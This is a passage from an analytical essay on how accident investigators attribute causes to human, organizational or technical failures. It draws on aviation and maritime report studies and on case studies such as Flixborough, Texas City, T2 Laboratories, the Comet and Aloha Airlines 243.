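| Company management, share of contributing factors | 10 of 35 (29%) | 19 of 71 (27%) |

(The text of the paper gives 56% for analyst J's first figure, but the counts in its table give 58%.)

The analysts put human error at 58% and 75%, but their figures differ by only one point when the two groups of findings are added together. They interpreted the same findings in much the same way and disagreed mainly about which ones to call causes.

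Across both analysts' classifications, management accounts for about 1% of the causes and 27% of the contributing factors. The investigators had not ranked their findings, so this contrast came from the analysts. Johnson and Holloway acknowledged that they had been "predisposed" to see human error as the more salient cause. For the same reason, management is likely to be almost absent from the primary causes listed in an accident database.

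They also checked whether investigators blamed operators less as Reason's ideas spread, and found no such trend between 1996 and 2002. If anything, the trend went the other way, since neither analyst found any management or regulatory causes in the reports from 1999 onwards. That evidence is weak, though, because one complicated accident from 1997 accounted for half of analyst J's management factors.

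Holloway and Johnson got different results for the United States. *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents* applied the method to 114 major NTSB reports from 1996 to 2004, covering aviation, railways, roads, shipping, pipelines and hazardous materials. Organizations accounted for about 50% of all the causes and contributing factors, individuals for about 31% and equipment for about 16%. Only 15 or 16 reports, depending on the analyst, cited an individual but no organization, while 33 or 40 cited an organization but no individual. Holloway and Johnson concluded that, contrary to a common complaint, the investigators in these cases did not stop as soon as they found someone to blame.

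The complaint has more support in aviation, where the two categories were nearly equal, at 44 to 47% for organizations and 42 to 43% for individuals. Nine of the 30 aviation reports cited individuals but no organization, more than half of the reports in the study that did so.

The counting method also favours organizational causes. In one accident, a bus driver fell asleep, and the NTSB criticized both the bus company and its parent company for poor oversight of drivers. The analyst counted this as two organizational causes. However, Holloway and Johnson counted all maintenance failures as individual causes to avoid exaggerating the role of organizations.

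The United States and Canada differ more in the share of accident causes classed as organizational than that share changed in most of the historical shifts the standard story is meant to explain. Johnson and Holloway, in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*, put the organizational share in aviation at 48% for the United States and 22% for Canada over roughly the same years, and in shipping at about 53% and 12 to 15%. Canadian investigators reported on more small charter vessels, owner-operators and private pilots, which involve little management that could fail. The two countries' agencies also trained their investigators differently and used different analytical methods. Johnson and Holloway could not determine how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

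Their Canadian shipping reports contain weak evidence that investigators' training affects which causes they assign. Organizational factors took up a growing share between 1996 and 2004, when Reason's work influenced the training of the board's investigators. However, the number of reports fell from 49 in the first year to four in the last, so the trend may not mean much.

### Causes that were there all along

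But a wider investigation can uncover real causes that earlier investigators missed. For example, the FAA did hold back its directive on the DC-10, even if an investigator's form had no category for that decision.

A wartime example strengthens the reply because it includes a test of the new explanation. In *State of science*, Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) recount how the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied the B-17 bomber, which had an unusual number of crash landings. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and next to each other, and busy pilots were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to one control and a wedge to the other, and these errors virtually disappeared. In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones showed that many other "pilot errors", a phrase they put in quotation marks, were also problems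 of cockpit design.

Chapanis reclassified these accidents from human error to technical failure, the opposite of the shift in the standard account. His explanation was better than the old one because it led to a remedy that worked.

The reply is sound, but it does not support the claim that causes shifted. If early accidents also had organizational causes, and wider investigation later revealed such causes, then investigators were seeing more of what was already there.

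Investigators can also search too widely for causes, and Reason himself came to think that they had. In a 1999 chapter he suggested that they were giving too much weight to causes remote in time and place from the accident. Such conditions are usually common to many organizations, most of which have no accident, so they explain little about why a particular organization had one. Managers can seldom do much about them either.

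The DC-10 crash shows the difference. The FAA's account mentions fierce competition among Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed to sell wide-body jets, and a strike at British Airways that filled the Turkish aircraft with stranded passengers. The strike doesn't explain why the door opened, and neither does the competition, which affected all three manufacturers. The unreleased directive is a much better candidate for a cause, because it concerned this door and a compulsory repair might well have saved the aircraft.

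### Coding old and new accidents alike

Researchers could test whether the causes or the methods changed by recoding accidents from several decades using one set of definitions, with at least two people coding each accident independently. If the shift disappeared, the old definitions had produced it; otherwise, the accidents themselves had probably changed.

Two studies come close. *Major Air Disasters* (Mínguez Barroso and Muñoz-Marrón, 2023) covers the deadliest commercial accident of each year from 1949 to 2020, leaving out sabotage, hijackings and one year with no qualifying accident. It sorts the causes stated for these 71 accidents into technical, human and organizational, and groups the accidents into periods based on ICAO's. The shares and the averages in the last column are calculated from the paper's counts.

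| Period | Accidents | Technical causes | Human causes | Organizational causes | Technical causes per accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–1969 | 21 | 28 (49%) | 23 (40%) | 2 (4%) | 1.3 |
| 1970–1990 | 21 | 27 (36%) | 36 (47%) | 13 (17%) | 1.3 |
| 1991–2011 | 21 | 37 (29%) | 66 (52%) | 25 (20%) | 1.8 |
| 2012–2020 | 8 | 11 (24%) | 18 (39%) | 17 (37%) | 1.4 |

The technical share of causes halved because investigators named more causes per accident, while the number of technical causes per accident did not fall. Investigators named 2.7 causes per accident in the first period and about six in the last two. Nearly all the additions were human or organizational, and the organizational share rose about tenfold. This looks like the best support so far for the standard story, but longer lists of causes would produce this pattern even if the accidents had stayed the same.

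The fall in technical main causes is harder to attribute to a change in how investigators assign causes. These causes fell from 23 to 16 to 11 over the first three periods, each with 21 accidents, while the total number of main causes changed much less. Over the same periods, technical contributing causes rose from 5 to 11 to 26. Equipment faults may have become less decisive because better aircraft gave crews more chance to cope with them, or investigators may have come to rank the same kinds of fault lower. The Canadian exercise shows how easily that ranking can change. Mínguez Barroso and Muñoz-Marrón also counted weather as technical, so the figures don't measure equipment faults alone. They are consistent with a modest real decline in technical failures, as are the long-run cause shares.

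The increase in organizational causes looks more like a product of how investigators assign causes. For the accidents of 1949 to 1969, investigators named only two organizational causes, yet 18 of their 35 recommendations were organizational. After the first crash in the sample, in which an overloaded aircraft lost an engine to fire, the regulator revoked the operator's licence. Officials evidently thought something was wrong with the company, even if they did not list it among the causes.

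The other study, by Johnson and Holloway, compares NTSB aviation reports from 1976–1984, 1996–2004 and 2004–2006. In their preliminary results, the share of operator error fell between the first two periods as the organizational share rose, and then operator error rose again in the third. The reversal is based on only about two years of reports.

Both studies coded what investigators had written, so neither fully removes the influence of the old stop rules. A stricter test would use the testimony, maintenance records and correspondence behind each report, though these would contain little evidence on questions nobody asked at the time. Humphreys and colleagues tried something similar in 1938 and still attributed no accident to a dispatcher.

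## What do accidents in the chemical and oil industries show?

Aviation records mostly show who or what investigators blamed, and seldom what anyone knew beforehand. Inquiries into explosions in the process industries, which include chemical plants, refineries and oil platforms, usually examine prior knowledge at length. This makes them a good test of the claim that early accidents come from ignorance and later ones from neglect. They are much less useful for testing whether the mix of causes has changed, because the statistics are limited.

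### Flixborough, 1974

On 1 June 1974 a cloud of vapour exploded at the Nypro works near Flixborough in eastern England, killing 28 people. The works made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. In one unit, a row of six reactors held hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, under pressure.

In late March, staff had found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor, which had a crack about six feet long. Managers met the next morning and decided to remove the reactor, bridge the gap with a pipe and restart. According to the court of inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), nobody at the meeting seems to have considered the bridge more than a routine plumbing job.

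The openings on either side of the gap were 28 inches wide and at different heights, and the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches wide. Workers welded three lengths of it into a dog-leg and fixed it between two bellows, which are flexible sleeves that let pipework expand. Internal pressure pushed on each bellows with a force of about 38 tonnes. Because the two ends were at different heights, these forces also tended to turn the pipe and push the bellows sideways, a load they cannot safely take. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody calculated the sideways forces or pressure-tested the pipe before fitting it. The pipe held for two months, then ruptured at a temperature and pressure somewhat higher than before, though no higher than careful operators might allow.

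The rupture was a failure to adopt a precaution that was already in print. A British Standard from 1971 included instructions to guide and anchor such pipework, and the bellows manufacturer's guide contained a warning, with diagrams, against using two bellows out of line without proper support. The court thought that Nypro's engineers would have seen the danger if they had read the guide.

Management clearly contributed too. The works engineer had left early in the year, and the company had not replaced him. In the meantime, an electrical engineer coordinated the department, though the court considered him unqualified for the job. Nypro had told its staff that they could consult an engineer at a subsidiary of the National Coal Board, which owned part of Nypro. That engineer told the court that, if he had been asked, he would have kept the plant shut until somebody had inspected the other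 reactors and found the cause of the crack. The court found no evidence that Nypro had put production before safety, but it had no doubt that managers overlooked the engineering problem because they wanted to restart the plant.

The court also found that little was known about when a cloud of vapour in the open air will explode, and that nobody involved in designing the plant had imagined a major disaster happening in an instant. The control room therefore stood close to the reactors, as was accepted practice, and 18 of the 28 victims died there. The court doubted that a stronger building would have saved them, because fierce fires followed the blast. Known precautions could therefore have prevented the explosion, though a lack of knowledge may have added to the number of deaths.

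Engineers have continued to argue about the physical sequence. The National Archives' *Flixborough, 1 June 1974* mentions new theories put forward since 1975, and the court spent much of its 70 days of hearings on a theory that a different pipe failed first. Even if a new theory changed the accepted technical cause, Nypro would still have installed the bridge without a proper design, as the company admitted early on.

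### Piper Alpha, 1988, and Texas City, 2005

The explosion and fires on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. The day crew had taken a pump out of service and removed its safety valve, leaving a metal plate over the opening. That night the other pump stopped. The night crew, who did not know about the missing valve, tried to start the first pump, and flammable hydrocarbons leaked out around the plate and exploded. The platform had a system of written permits meant to prevent such mistakes, but a worker's death there in 1987 had already exposed weaknesses in the permits and in the handover between shifts.

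Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, examined more than the pump. Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues (2017), in *Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha*, report his findings that oil and gas processing had become exceedingly complex and that the systems for managing safety were too fragmented and too inconsistently applied to cope with it. They note that investigators had found similar shortcomings a decade earlier at Three Mile Island, in the much younger nuclear power industry.

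On 23 March 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, called the disaster the worst industrial accident in the United States since 1990. Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance, and for more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out, contrary to the written procedure. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood 158 feet high, while the control screen showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not go off. The liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top and forced open the relief valves. It then filled a drum connected to an open stack and shot out of the stack. The engine of an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. All the dead were in or near temporary office trailers, some only 121 feet from the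 drum.

The board's investigators found that the danger of the drum was already known. The usual remedy was a flare, which burns escaping vapour safely. In 1992 OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, cited a similar drum as unsafe. It withdrew the citation in a settlement after Amoco, then the refinery's owner, argued that the design was consistent with industry standards. Amoco replaced the drum in 1997 with similar equipment, although its own safety standards called for something like a flare. BP's engineers proposed a flare in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option. The stack had already released flammable material in eight serious incidents, none of which Amoco or BP investigated. This was a clearer adoption failure than Flixborough, where the engineers had not read the warning.

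There were also many organizational factors. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP set targets to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, even though much of the refinery was in disrepair. The central training staff shrank from 28 to eight. The operators were probably exhausted after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. One of the key risks recorded for 2005 was "Texas City kills someone", yet managers took comfort from a low rate of personal injuries, which is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

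As in aviation, how far up the company investigators looked depended on their stop rule. EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports that BP's own investigation traced the refinery's problems only as far as the managers at Texas City, while the board traced them to the top of the corporation. The board modelled its work on the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which gave organizational causes as much weight as technical ones. The Flixborough court, which the government had asked to report quickly, decided not to investigate general policy on the siting and layout of plants. These choices explain some of the contrast between the two reports, but the vacant post at Nypro and the budget cuts at BP were real whatever method the investigators used.

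### How often was the hazard already documented?

Famous disasters may not be typical. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) covers a larger set of 167 serious incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001 in which a chemical reaction went out of control. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. The board's staff searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical literature and news reports. They left out transport, laboratories, mining and explosives manufacturing.

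More than 90% of the incidents involved hazards that were documented in literature available to the industry. This is the best statistical evidence here against the idea that most chemical accidents come from unknown hazards, but it has two weaknesses. First, the board's wording suggests that it checked what was documented by 2002, not what was in print when each accident happened. Some of the hazards involved in accidents in the early 1980s may have entered the literature because of those accidents. Second, the board could not determine the type of hazard in 19% of the incidents, and it is unclear how many of these it counted as documented. Even if it wrongly counted all of them, the documented share would still be more than 70%.

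The sources gave causes for only 37 of the incidents. An incident could have several causes, and the percentages below are only a selection from the board's list, so they do not add up to 100.

| Cause | Incidents | Share of the 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate procedures for storing or handling reactive chemicals | 17 | 46% |
| Inadequate evaluation of hazards | 16 | 43% |
| Inadequate training | 10 | 27% |
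| Inadequate identification of hazards | 9 | 24% |
| Design that did too little to prevent human error | 9 | 24% |
| Inadequate review of changes to the plant or process | 6 | 16% |
| Previously unknown hazard | 1 | 3% |

The single unknown hazard agrees well with the figure of more than 90%. However, the table cannot show whether organizational factors outnumber technical failures, because the board defined a "cause" here as an inadequate safety management practice. A broken valve could appear only as a failure to inspect or maintain it.

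Only a quarter of the accidents involved a chemical reactor, and about 30% happened outside chemical manufacturing, mostly where people stored or handled chemicals in bulk. At a leather company in Michigan in 1999, a supervisor mistook a delivery of sodium hydrosulfide for the chemical that usually arrived on his shift, and sent the driver to the wrong tank. The chemicals mixed in the tank and gave off hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas that killed the driver. Someone running a tannery may not know about such a hazard, even though any chemist could look it up.

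### T2 Laboratories and what nobody had published

T2 Laboratories, a 12-person firm in Jacksonville, Florida, looks at first like an exception. On 19 December 2007 its reactor exploded during the 175th batch of a gasoline additive, killing four people, including one of the two owners, and injuring 32. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) gives the root cause as the firm's failure to recognize the danger of a runaway reaction, in which the reaction produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it and the rising temperature speeds up the reaction.

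The recipe contained two heat-producing reactions, and the owners were probably unaware of the second. In the intended one, molten sodium reacted with an organic compound. The cooling system then most likely failed, and above about 199°C the sodium began to react with the solvent, diglyme. When the board had the recipe tested in a sealed cell, this second reaction raised the temperature by about 1,300°C per minute and burst the cell. One of the owners, a chemist, had seen nothing alarming when he tried out the process in a one-litre glass reactor, but his tests had never gone above 193°C.

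It is unclear how much was known outside the firm about the hazards of T2's process. The board searched the literature and found old patents for the additive but nothing on the reactive hazards of making it. The solvent's behaviour may have been better known. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading* describes the solvent, diglyme, as known to decompose at around 200°C in the presence of strong bases. It also gives a general rule that a batch should stay at least 100°C below the temperature at which a dangerous reaction starts. T2 routinely ran at up to about 190°C. The Roundtable was writing after the accident, so this does not establish how widely chemists knew about the solvent's behaviour in 2007.

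Standard methods could have given the owners the answer even if they never found it in print. One was the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team goes through a design part by part and asks what would happen if the flow, temperature or pressure were wrong. The British company ICI developed it in 1963, according to TU Delft's *History of Safety Science*. One of T2's design consultants had said that the firm needed a HAZOP, but the board found no evidence that anyone carried it out. The board thought a thorough one would probably have revealed the need for further tests. Equipment for those tests was on the market, and the board's own test programme consisted of 12 small experiments.

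T2 also had warnings when three of its first ten batches heated up unexpectedly. The firm kept adjusting the recipe without stopping to find out why, and later increased the batch size by a third. A safety disc set to burst at 75 pounds per square inch instead of 400 would probably have relieved the pressure before the second reaction began.

So T2 was also an adoption failure, although an unusual one. The literature already described how to discover the hazard, even though it may well not have described the hazard itself. An unpublished hazard is a knowledge gap only if no available test would have revealed it. Still, it would be unfair to blame only carelessness. Both owners had degrees and experience in the chemical industry, but neither had worked with reactive processes. In a 2006 survey of 180 American chemical engineering departments, which the board cites, only 11% required students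 to study process safety.

### The missing series

Neither the disasters nor the board's study can show whether the mix of causes has changed. The board warned against inferring trends from its 167 incidents because reporting was incomplete. OSHA's inspection database contained 70% of the incidents but did not label any as reactive. Of the incidents between mid-1994 and mid-1999, companies had reported only a quarter to the Environmental Protection Agency. An international database run by the Institution of Chemical Engineers held 12,000 incidents in 2002, with lessons recorded for about one in four.

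Swuste and colleagues had the same trouble with their list of major accidents in the oil and process industries. They could not calculate rates or trends because they did not know how many accidents had gone unreported or how many plants had been operating. Accident rates are easier to calculate in aviation, where flights are counted.

eMARS, the European Union's database of major industrial accidents, is a more promising place to look for a long series, since national authorities have been sending in reports since the 1980s. But those authorities may differ in how they assign causes, as American and Canadian transport investigators did. A rising share of organizational causes in such a database would still need the kind of recoding that researchers have begun in aviation.

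### Do organizations decay as plants age?

Without a long data series, the case for a shift towards organizational causes rests largely on theories of how organizations go wrong over time. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner argued that a disaster has an "incubation period", during which events that conflict with people's beliefs about hazards build up unnoticed or misunderstood. Reason's idea of latent failures is closely related.

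In 1997, Jens Rasmussen described how everyday practice moves towards the limits of safe operation as managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort. Because plants have several layers of protection, a step in that direction usually has no visible consequence, so people come to treat it as normal and take another.

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at ICI for many years, argued that organizations forget what their accidents taught them because experienced people leave and their successors drop precautions whose purpose nobody has explained to them. The same accident then happens again, sometimes in the same company.

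Texas City fits all three accounts. The eight earlier releases look like incubation, the budget cuts like pressure towards the limits of safety, and the antiquated drum like a lesson that had not lasted. But all the cases behind these theories ended badly. Turner worked from 84 official British reports, all on accidents and disasters. Refineries that cut their budgets and ignored small releases without having an explosion do not get a public inquiry, and without data on such refineries, nobody can say how much these conditions raise the risk. Swuste and colleagues concluded that by 1988 the theories could explain disasters but could not predict their probability.

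A little evidence for Rasmussen's account goes beyond single events. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined records of earlier startups at Texas City and found that the liquid in the tower had risen too high in most of them. The dangerous practice on the day of the explosion was therefore close to routine, as Rasmussen would have predicted. The records don't establish that the practice had become worse over the years, or that cost pressure was the reason.

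The board's finding that more than 90% of reactive incidents involved documented hazards is ambiguous evidence for Kletz's account. An organization can forget only what it once knew, and T2's owners had apparently never known about the second reaction. At Texas City, BP failed to apply the lessons of a British government investigation into incidents at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland. That was a failure to pass on lessons, which needs a different remedy from forgetting them. In 2022 a naphtha release and fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) notes that the board's report on that fire cited Texas City as one of several incidents that investigators had already reported on publicly.

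The evidence is weakest on the link with age. Nypro had finished the unit that exploded at Flixborough only in 1972, and T2 had been making its additive for less than four years. Piper Alpha had been producing oil for about 12 years, and the drum at Texas City had a 1950s design. All four sites had serious organizational failures despite these differences in age. At Flixborough, the dangerous pipe was in place for only two months. Equipment also wears out with age, so an older plant could just as easily have more technical failures, and at Texas City several instruments did not work.

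It also matters whether maturity refers to the industry or to a particular process. Nypro belonged to an old industry, but its cyclohexane process was new to the site and came with an expansion meant to more than triple output. The court observed that better technology and growing experience make the chemical industry steadily safer, but that new processes and larger plants offset part of this gain because they can bring problems that differ in kind as well as size.

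## Why do technical failures become rarer, and why do they return?

The Flixborough court observed that experience makes chemical plants safer, but that new processes undo part of the gain. Aviation records are good enough to show how both effects work. Mechanical accidents are now far rarer per flight than in the 1960s. Oster, Strong and Zorn (2013), in *Analyzing aviation safety*, credit better components, more reliable engines and careful investigation of past crashes.

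### From a crash to a rule

The de Havilland Comet was the world's first operational jet airliner. Five crashed or burned in its first four years of service, killing 110 people, according to *Recovery position* (Ridgway). *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes the two losses in the first four months of 1954. The first aircraft fell into the sea, and investigators could not establish the cause until a second one crashed. The cause was metal fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads. Pressurized air stretched the cabin on every flight, and the corners of the square windows concentrated the stress until the metal broke. Airliners have had oval windows ever since.

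Several things had to happen for that lesson to last. Airlines had to fly the Comet enough for the fault to appear, and investigators had to recover the evidence, which voice and data recorders now make easier. Someone then had to turn the diagnosis into a rule or standard practice. Finally, later airliners had to resemble the Comet closely enough for the rule about windows to apply, which meant still having pressurized metal cabins with windows.

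The process can break down at any of these points. Investigators diagnosed the problem with the DC-10's cargo door, but the FAA never issued the rule. When the process works, rival manufacturers benefit too. Ridgway notes that Boeing was able to learn from the Comet, and *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* (1994) describes how manufacturers study the accidents and breakdowns of earlier models when they design new ones.

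It is debatable whether a true knowledge gap caused the Comet crashes. Engineers had known about fatigue for more than a century, but not how it would affect the Comet's cabin. An article in American Scientist mentions a paper on the unexpected breakage of railway axles that William Rankine presented in 1843. Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that pressure tests of the Comet missed the danger because they did not reproduce some important conditions of real flight. The Comet was therefore closer to a knowledge gap than T2's reactor, whose owners never ran the standard tests. But a more realistic test might have found the cracks before the crashes.

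### Accident rates by generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations. The rates below are ten-year averages per million flights, and each is the latest Airbus gives for that generation.

| Generation | Typical technology | In service from | Fatal accidents | Hull losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dials and gauges, early automatic flight systems | 1952 | 2.45 | 4.48 |
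| 2 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1964 | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | Electronic displays, better navigation | 1980 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | Fly-by-wire | 1988 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

(In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass on the pilot's commands and can stop the aircraft from going beyond safe limits.)

The fatal accident rate is about 60 times lower in the last row than in the first, but better aircraft explain only part of the difference. The figures for the first generation end around 1981, so the comparison also reflects decades of improvement in training, weather forecasting and air traffic control. Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer, because both sets of figures run to 2025. Their rates differ by a factor of about 3.5, though even that may partly reflect which airlines fly the older aircraft. The hull-loss figures are also biased against older aircraft, because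 insurers are quicker to write off an aircraft that is worth less. Airbus also has an interest in the comparison, as its own aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025.

These rates also cover accidents of all kinds, so they don't measure technical failure. Much of the improvement that Airbus attributes to technology came from equipment that helps pilots avoid mistakes or survive them. Between the second and third generations, the rate of fatal accidents in which a controllable aircraft flew into the ground fell by 87%. Between the third and fourth, the rate for loss of control in flight fell by 91%.

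### Did new aircraft start out worse?

If new designs bring new faults, each generation should start with a worse record than the mature one it replaces. Airbus's curves are little help for checking this, because each starts in the generation's tenth year with an average for the whole first decade, which would hide a bad first year or two.

The change from propellers to jets is the best candidate for a bad start. Weener noted that the early jets landed faster, needed longer runways and were less forgiving to fly than the older propeller aircraft. He thought their high accident rate could reflect old technology in a new operating environment. Boeing reports that the fatal accident rate then fell dramatically in the first decade of jet travel. This fits a bad start, but neither source gives a rate for the propeller airliners of the 1950s to compare with the early jets' rate. The 1938 study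 found that newer aircraft had more accidents, but it couldn't compare accident rates either, because it lacked figures for how much the aircraft flew.

Boeing's figures for individual models allow a closer comparison. They are rates per million departures over each model's whole life up to 2025.

| Model | Hull losses with deaths | Rate of hull losses with deaths | Rate of all hull losses |
|---|---|---|---|
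| 737-100/-200 | 51 | 0.87 | 1.76 |
| 737-300/-400/-500 | 21 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 11 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| A320 family | 14 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| A320neo family | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The 737's accident rate fell with each new version until the MAX, whose rate is more than three times its predecessor's. The MAX's rate is based on only two accidents, which implies about seven million departures. Over that many departures, an aircraft exactly as safe as its predecessor would have about a one in eight chance of two or more such accidents. But that calculation treats the crashes as unrelated, and both involved the same new flight-control software, so chance is a poor explanation. The A320neo, also a revision of an older aircraft, shows no sign of a high early accident rate.

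So new models do not generally start out worse. The cases that look worst are a complete change of technology in the 1950s and one unlucky or badly judged change to an old design. The records are too limited to show how often either kind of change has gone wrong.

### Bridges that were one step too far

In bridge engineering, technical failures have recurred over a longer period. In his 1977 doctoral thesis, Paul Sibly studied collapses that occurred after engineers extended an existing design or building method to a new situation. According to American Scientist's *Past and Future Failures* (2004), he and his supervisor, Alastair Walker, noticed that these collapses had happened about 30 years apart. Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse Kind of* lists five: the Dee bridge in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and West Gate in 1970.

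Before these failures, engineers had been making spans longer or more slender, trusting their calculations more, or reducing the margin of safety. Each success encouraged the next step, until an effect they had safely ignored caused a collapse. Wind barely moves a heavy, stiff bridge deck, but the deck at Tacoma Narrows was so light and narrow that a moderate gale twisted it apart. At Quebec, the supporting steel buckled under the weight of an exceptionally long span. West Gate was a box-girder bridge, a hollow beam made of thin steel plates, and the plates buckled during construction.

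Some of the physics at Tacoma Narrows was new, but wind had wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and the designers had partly forgotten that danger. Henry Petroski, a professor of civil engineering at Duke University, gave forgetting a central role in his explanation of such failures. He argued that a new generation of engineers takes about 30 years to emerge and then ignores the old lessons.

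The collapses are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart, but this regularity is impressive only if the five bridges were chosen from a complete list without regard to their dates. If the three middle collapses had fallen at random between 1847 and 1970, the chance of every gap being at least 28 years would be about 1 in 1,400. However, the list omits major collapses. US Deadly Events' *1967 — Dec 15, Silver Bridge Collapse* describes one that killed 46 people on the border of Ohio and West Virginia. Adding it would split the last gap into gaps of 27 and three years.

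A defender of the cycle could fairly answer that the Silver Bridge does not belong on the list, because it did not collapse from engineers stretching a design too far. Corrosion and fatigue had enlarged a flaw in one link of its suspension chain over 40 years, and when engineers designed the bridge in 1927, they did not know these processes could occur in such a bridge. That makes it a better example of a knowledge gap than most of the bridges on the list. But if analysts decide case by case which collapses count, a regular pattern becomes much easier to find.

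Petroski's forecasts are a better test, because he made them before he knew the result. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, he predicted that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables attached directly to its towers, would fail catastrophically in or around 2000. By 2004 he was offering footbridges as the latest example of the cycle. The obvious candidate was London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed under its first crowds in 2000 and closed until engineers had fitted dampers, but never collapsed. An article from the American Institute of Steel Construction, AISC (2006), suggested that either the closure could count as a major failure, making the next one due around 2030, or the real failure was a bit late. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, Petroski told Discover that this "might still be in the range".

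A prediction that so many different events can fulfil isn't worth much. The explanation for the timing is also weak, because engineers retire every year, not all at once every 30 years. In *The 30 year failure cycle*, Brady (2013) asked whether the pattern was a coincidence. Most likely, the 30-year interval comes from how the failures were selected, but the problem of overstretched designs is real. Nobody in this debate has counted the bridges that engineers lengthened without a failure, so we don't know how dangerous it is to stretch a design.

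### Aloha Airlines 243

An old design can also fail in a way that surprises its makers, even if nobody has stretched it. Downer uses the term **epistemic accident** for an accident caused by a reasonable but false engineering belief. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, the Boeing 737 was flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when 18 feet of the cabin's skin tore away. A flight attendant disappeared through the hole and 65 people were injured, but the pilots landed the plane.

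Boeing's engineers had expected any tear to stay small. They had divided the aluminium skin into ten-inch squares edged with "tear straps", which were supposed to turn a crack aside so that a single panel flapped open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, because they thought the worst damage would come from a broken engine blade. To test the design, they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, the equivalent of twice its intended life, without producing any major cracks.

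The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had mostly flown short flights in warm, salty air. The glue between its sheets of metal had not bonded properly, so salt water got in, and the resulting corrosion put extra stress on the rivets. Small cracks formed around many neighbouring rivets. Engineers knew this could happen, but they believed that no such crack could grow from invisible to 40 inches between two inspections. Instead, a row of small cracks suddenly joined into one that was too long for the straps to stop. Testing had not revealed this problem because the test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued.

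Downer argues that accidents like this are more likely in novel designs, where engineers have less experience to correct their beliefs. They are also likely to happen again until somebody finds the cause, because every similar aircraft has the same fault. He thinks that if Flight 243 had vanished into the Pacific, similar accidents would surely have followed. In what the sociologist Charles Perrow calls "normal accidents", by contrast, several trivial faults combine by chance in a complicated system. The same combination is unlikely to occur twice, and engineers learn little from it about the individual parts.

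The NTSB instead criticized Aloha's maintenance programme, and the airline replied that it had complied with all the FAA's requirements. The industry had also known for some time that poor bonding could crack the skin of early 737s, which makes the accident look more like an adoption failure than Downer's account suggests. The two accounts have different stop rules, with the NTSB's ending at the airline's inspections and Downer's at the belief that made those inspections seem adequate.

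Downer answers that he uses Aloha as an illustration, and that epistemic accidents must exist even if Aloha was not one. This is hard to fault logically, since engineers do hold some reasonable beliefs that are false. But it doesn't show how common such accidents are, and Downer himself allows that organizational errors may cause most avoidable accidents. He also applies the term broadly, counting the failures of the DC-10's cargo door as epistemic. That may be right for the first failure, near Windsor, but not for the later crash near Paris, because once investigators have explained an epistemic accident, a repetition is an adoption failure.

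### Can other industries copy the airliner?

After studying why aircraft fail, Downer examined why they fail so rarely in a 2017 paper and in *Rational Accidents* (2024). American regulators require each safety-critical system on an airliner to average more than a billion flight-hours between failures. Testing one system for that long would take over 114,000 years, so engineers test its parts and multiply their failure probabilities. If either of two parts can do the job alone, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given occasion, multiplying gives a 1 in 100 million chance that both fail.

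The multiplication works only if the parts fail independently. Suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both parts. The chance of losing both is then about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher than the calculated figure. A twin-engine airplane, for example, can keep flying after losing one engine, but a flock of birds can disable both.

Airliners have mostly turned out about as reliable as regulators predicted, even though predictions made this way ought to be unreliable. Downer attributes this to regulators relying in practice on the record of earlier aircraft that were nearly the same. This depends on two quantities. **Service experience** is the accumulated use of a design, during which its faults can appear and be fixed. **Design turnover** is the fraction of a system that its makers replace from one version to the next. Airliners have a great deal of service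 experience and low turnover, so rare faults have time to appear and the remedies still fit the next aircraft. According to Airbus, the fourth generation alone had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025.

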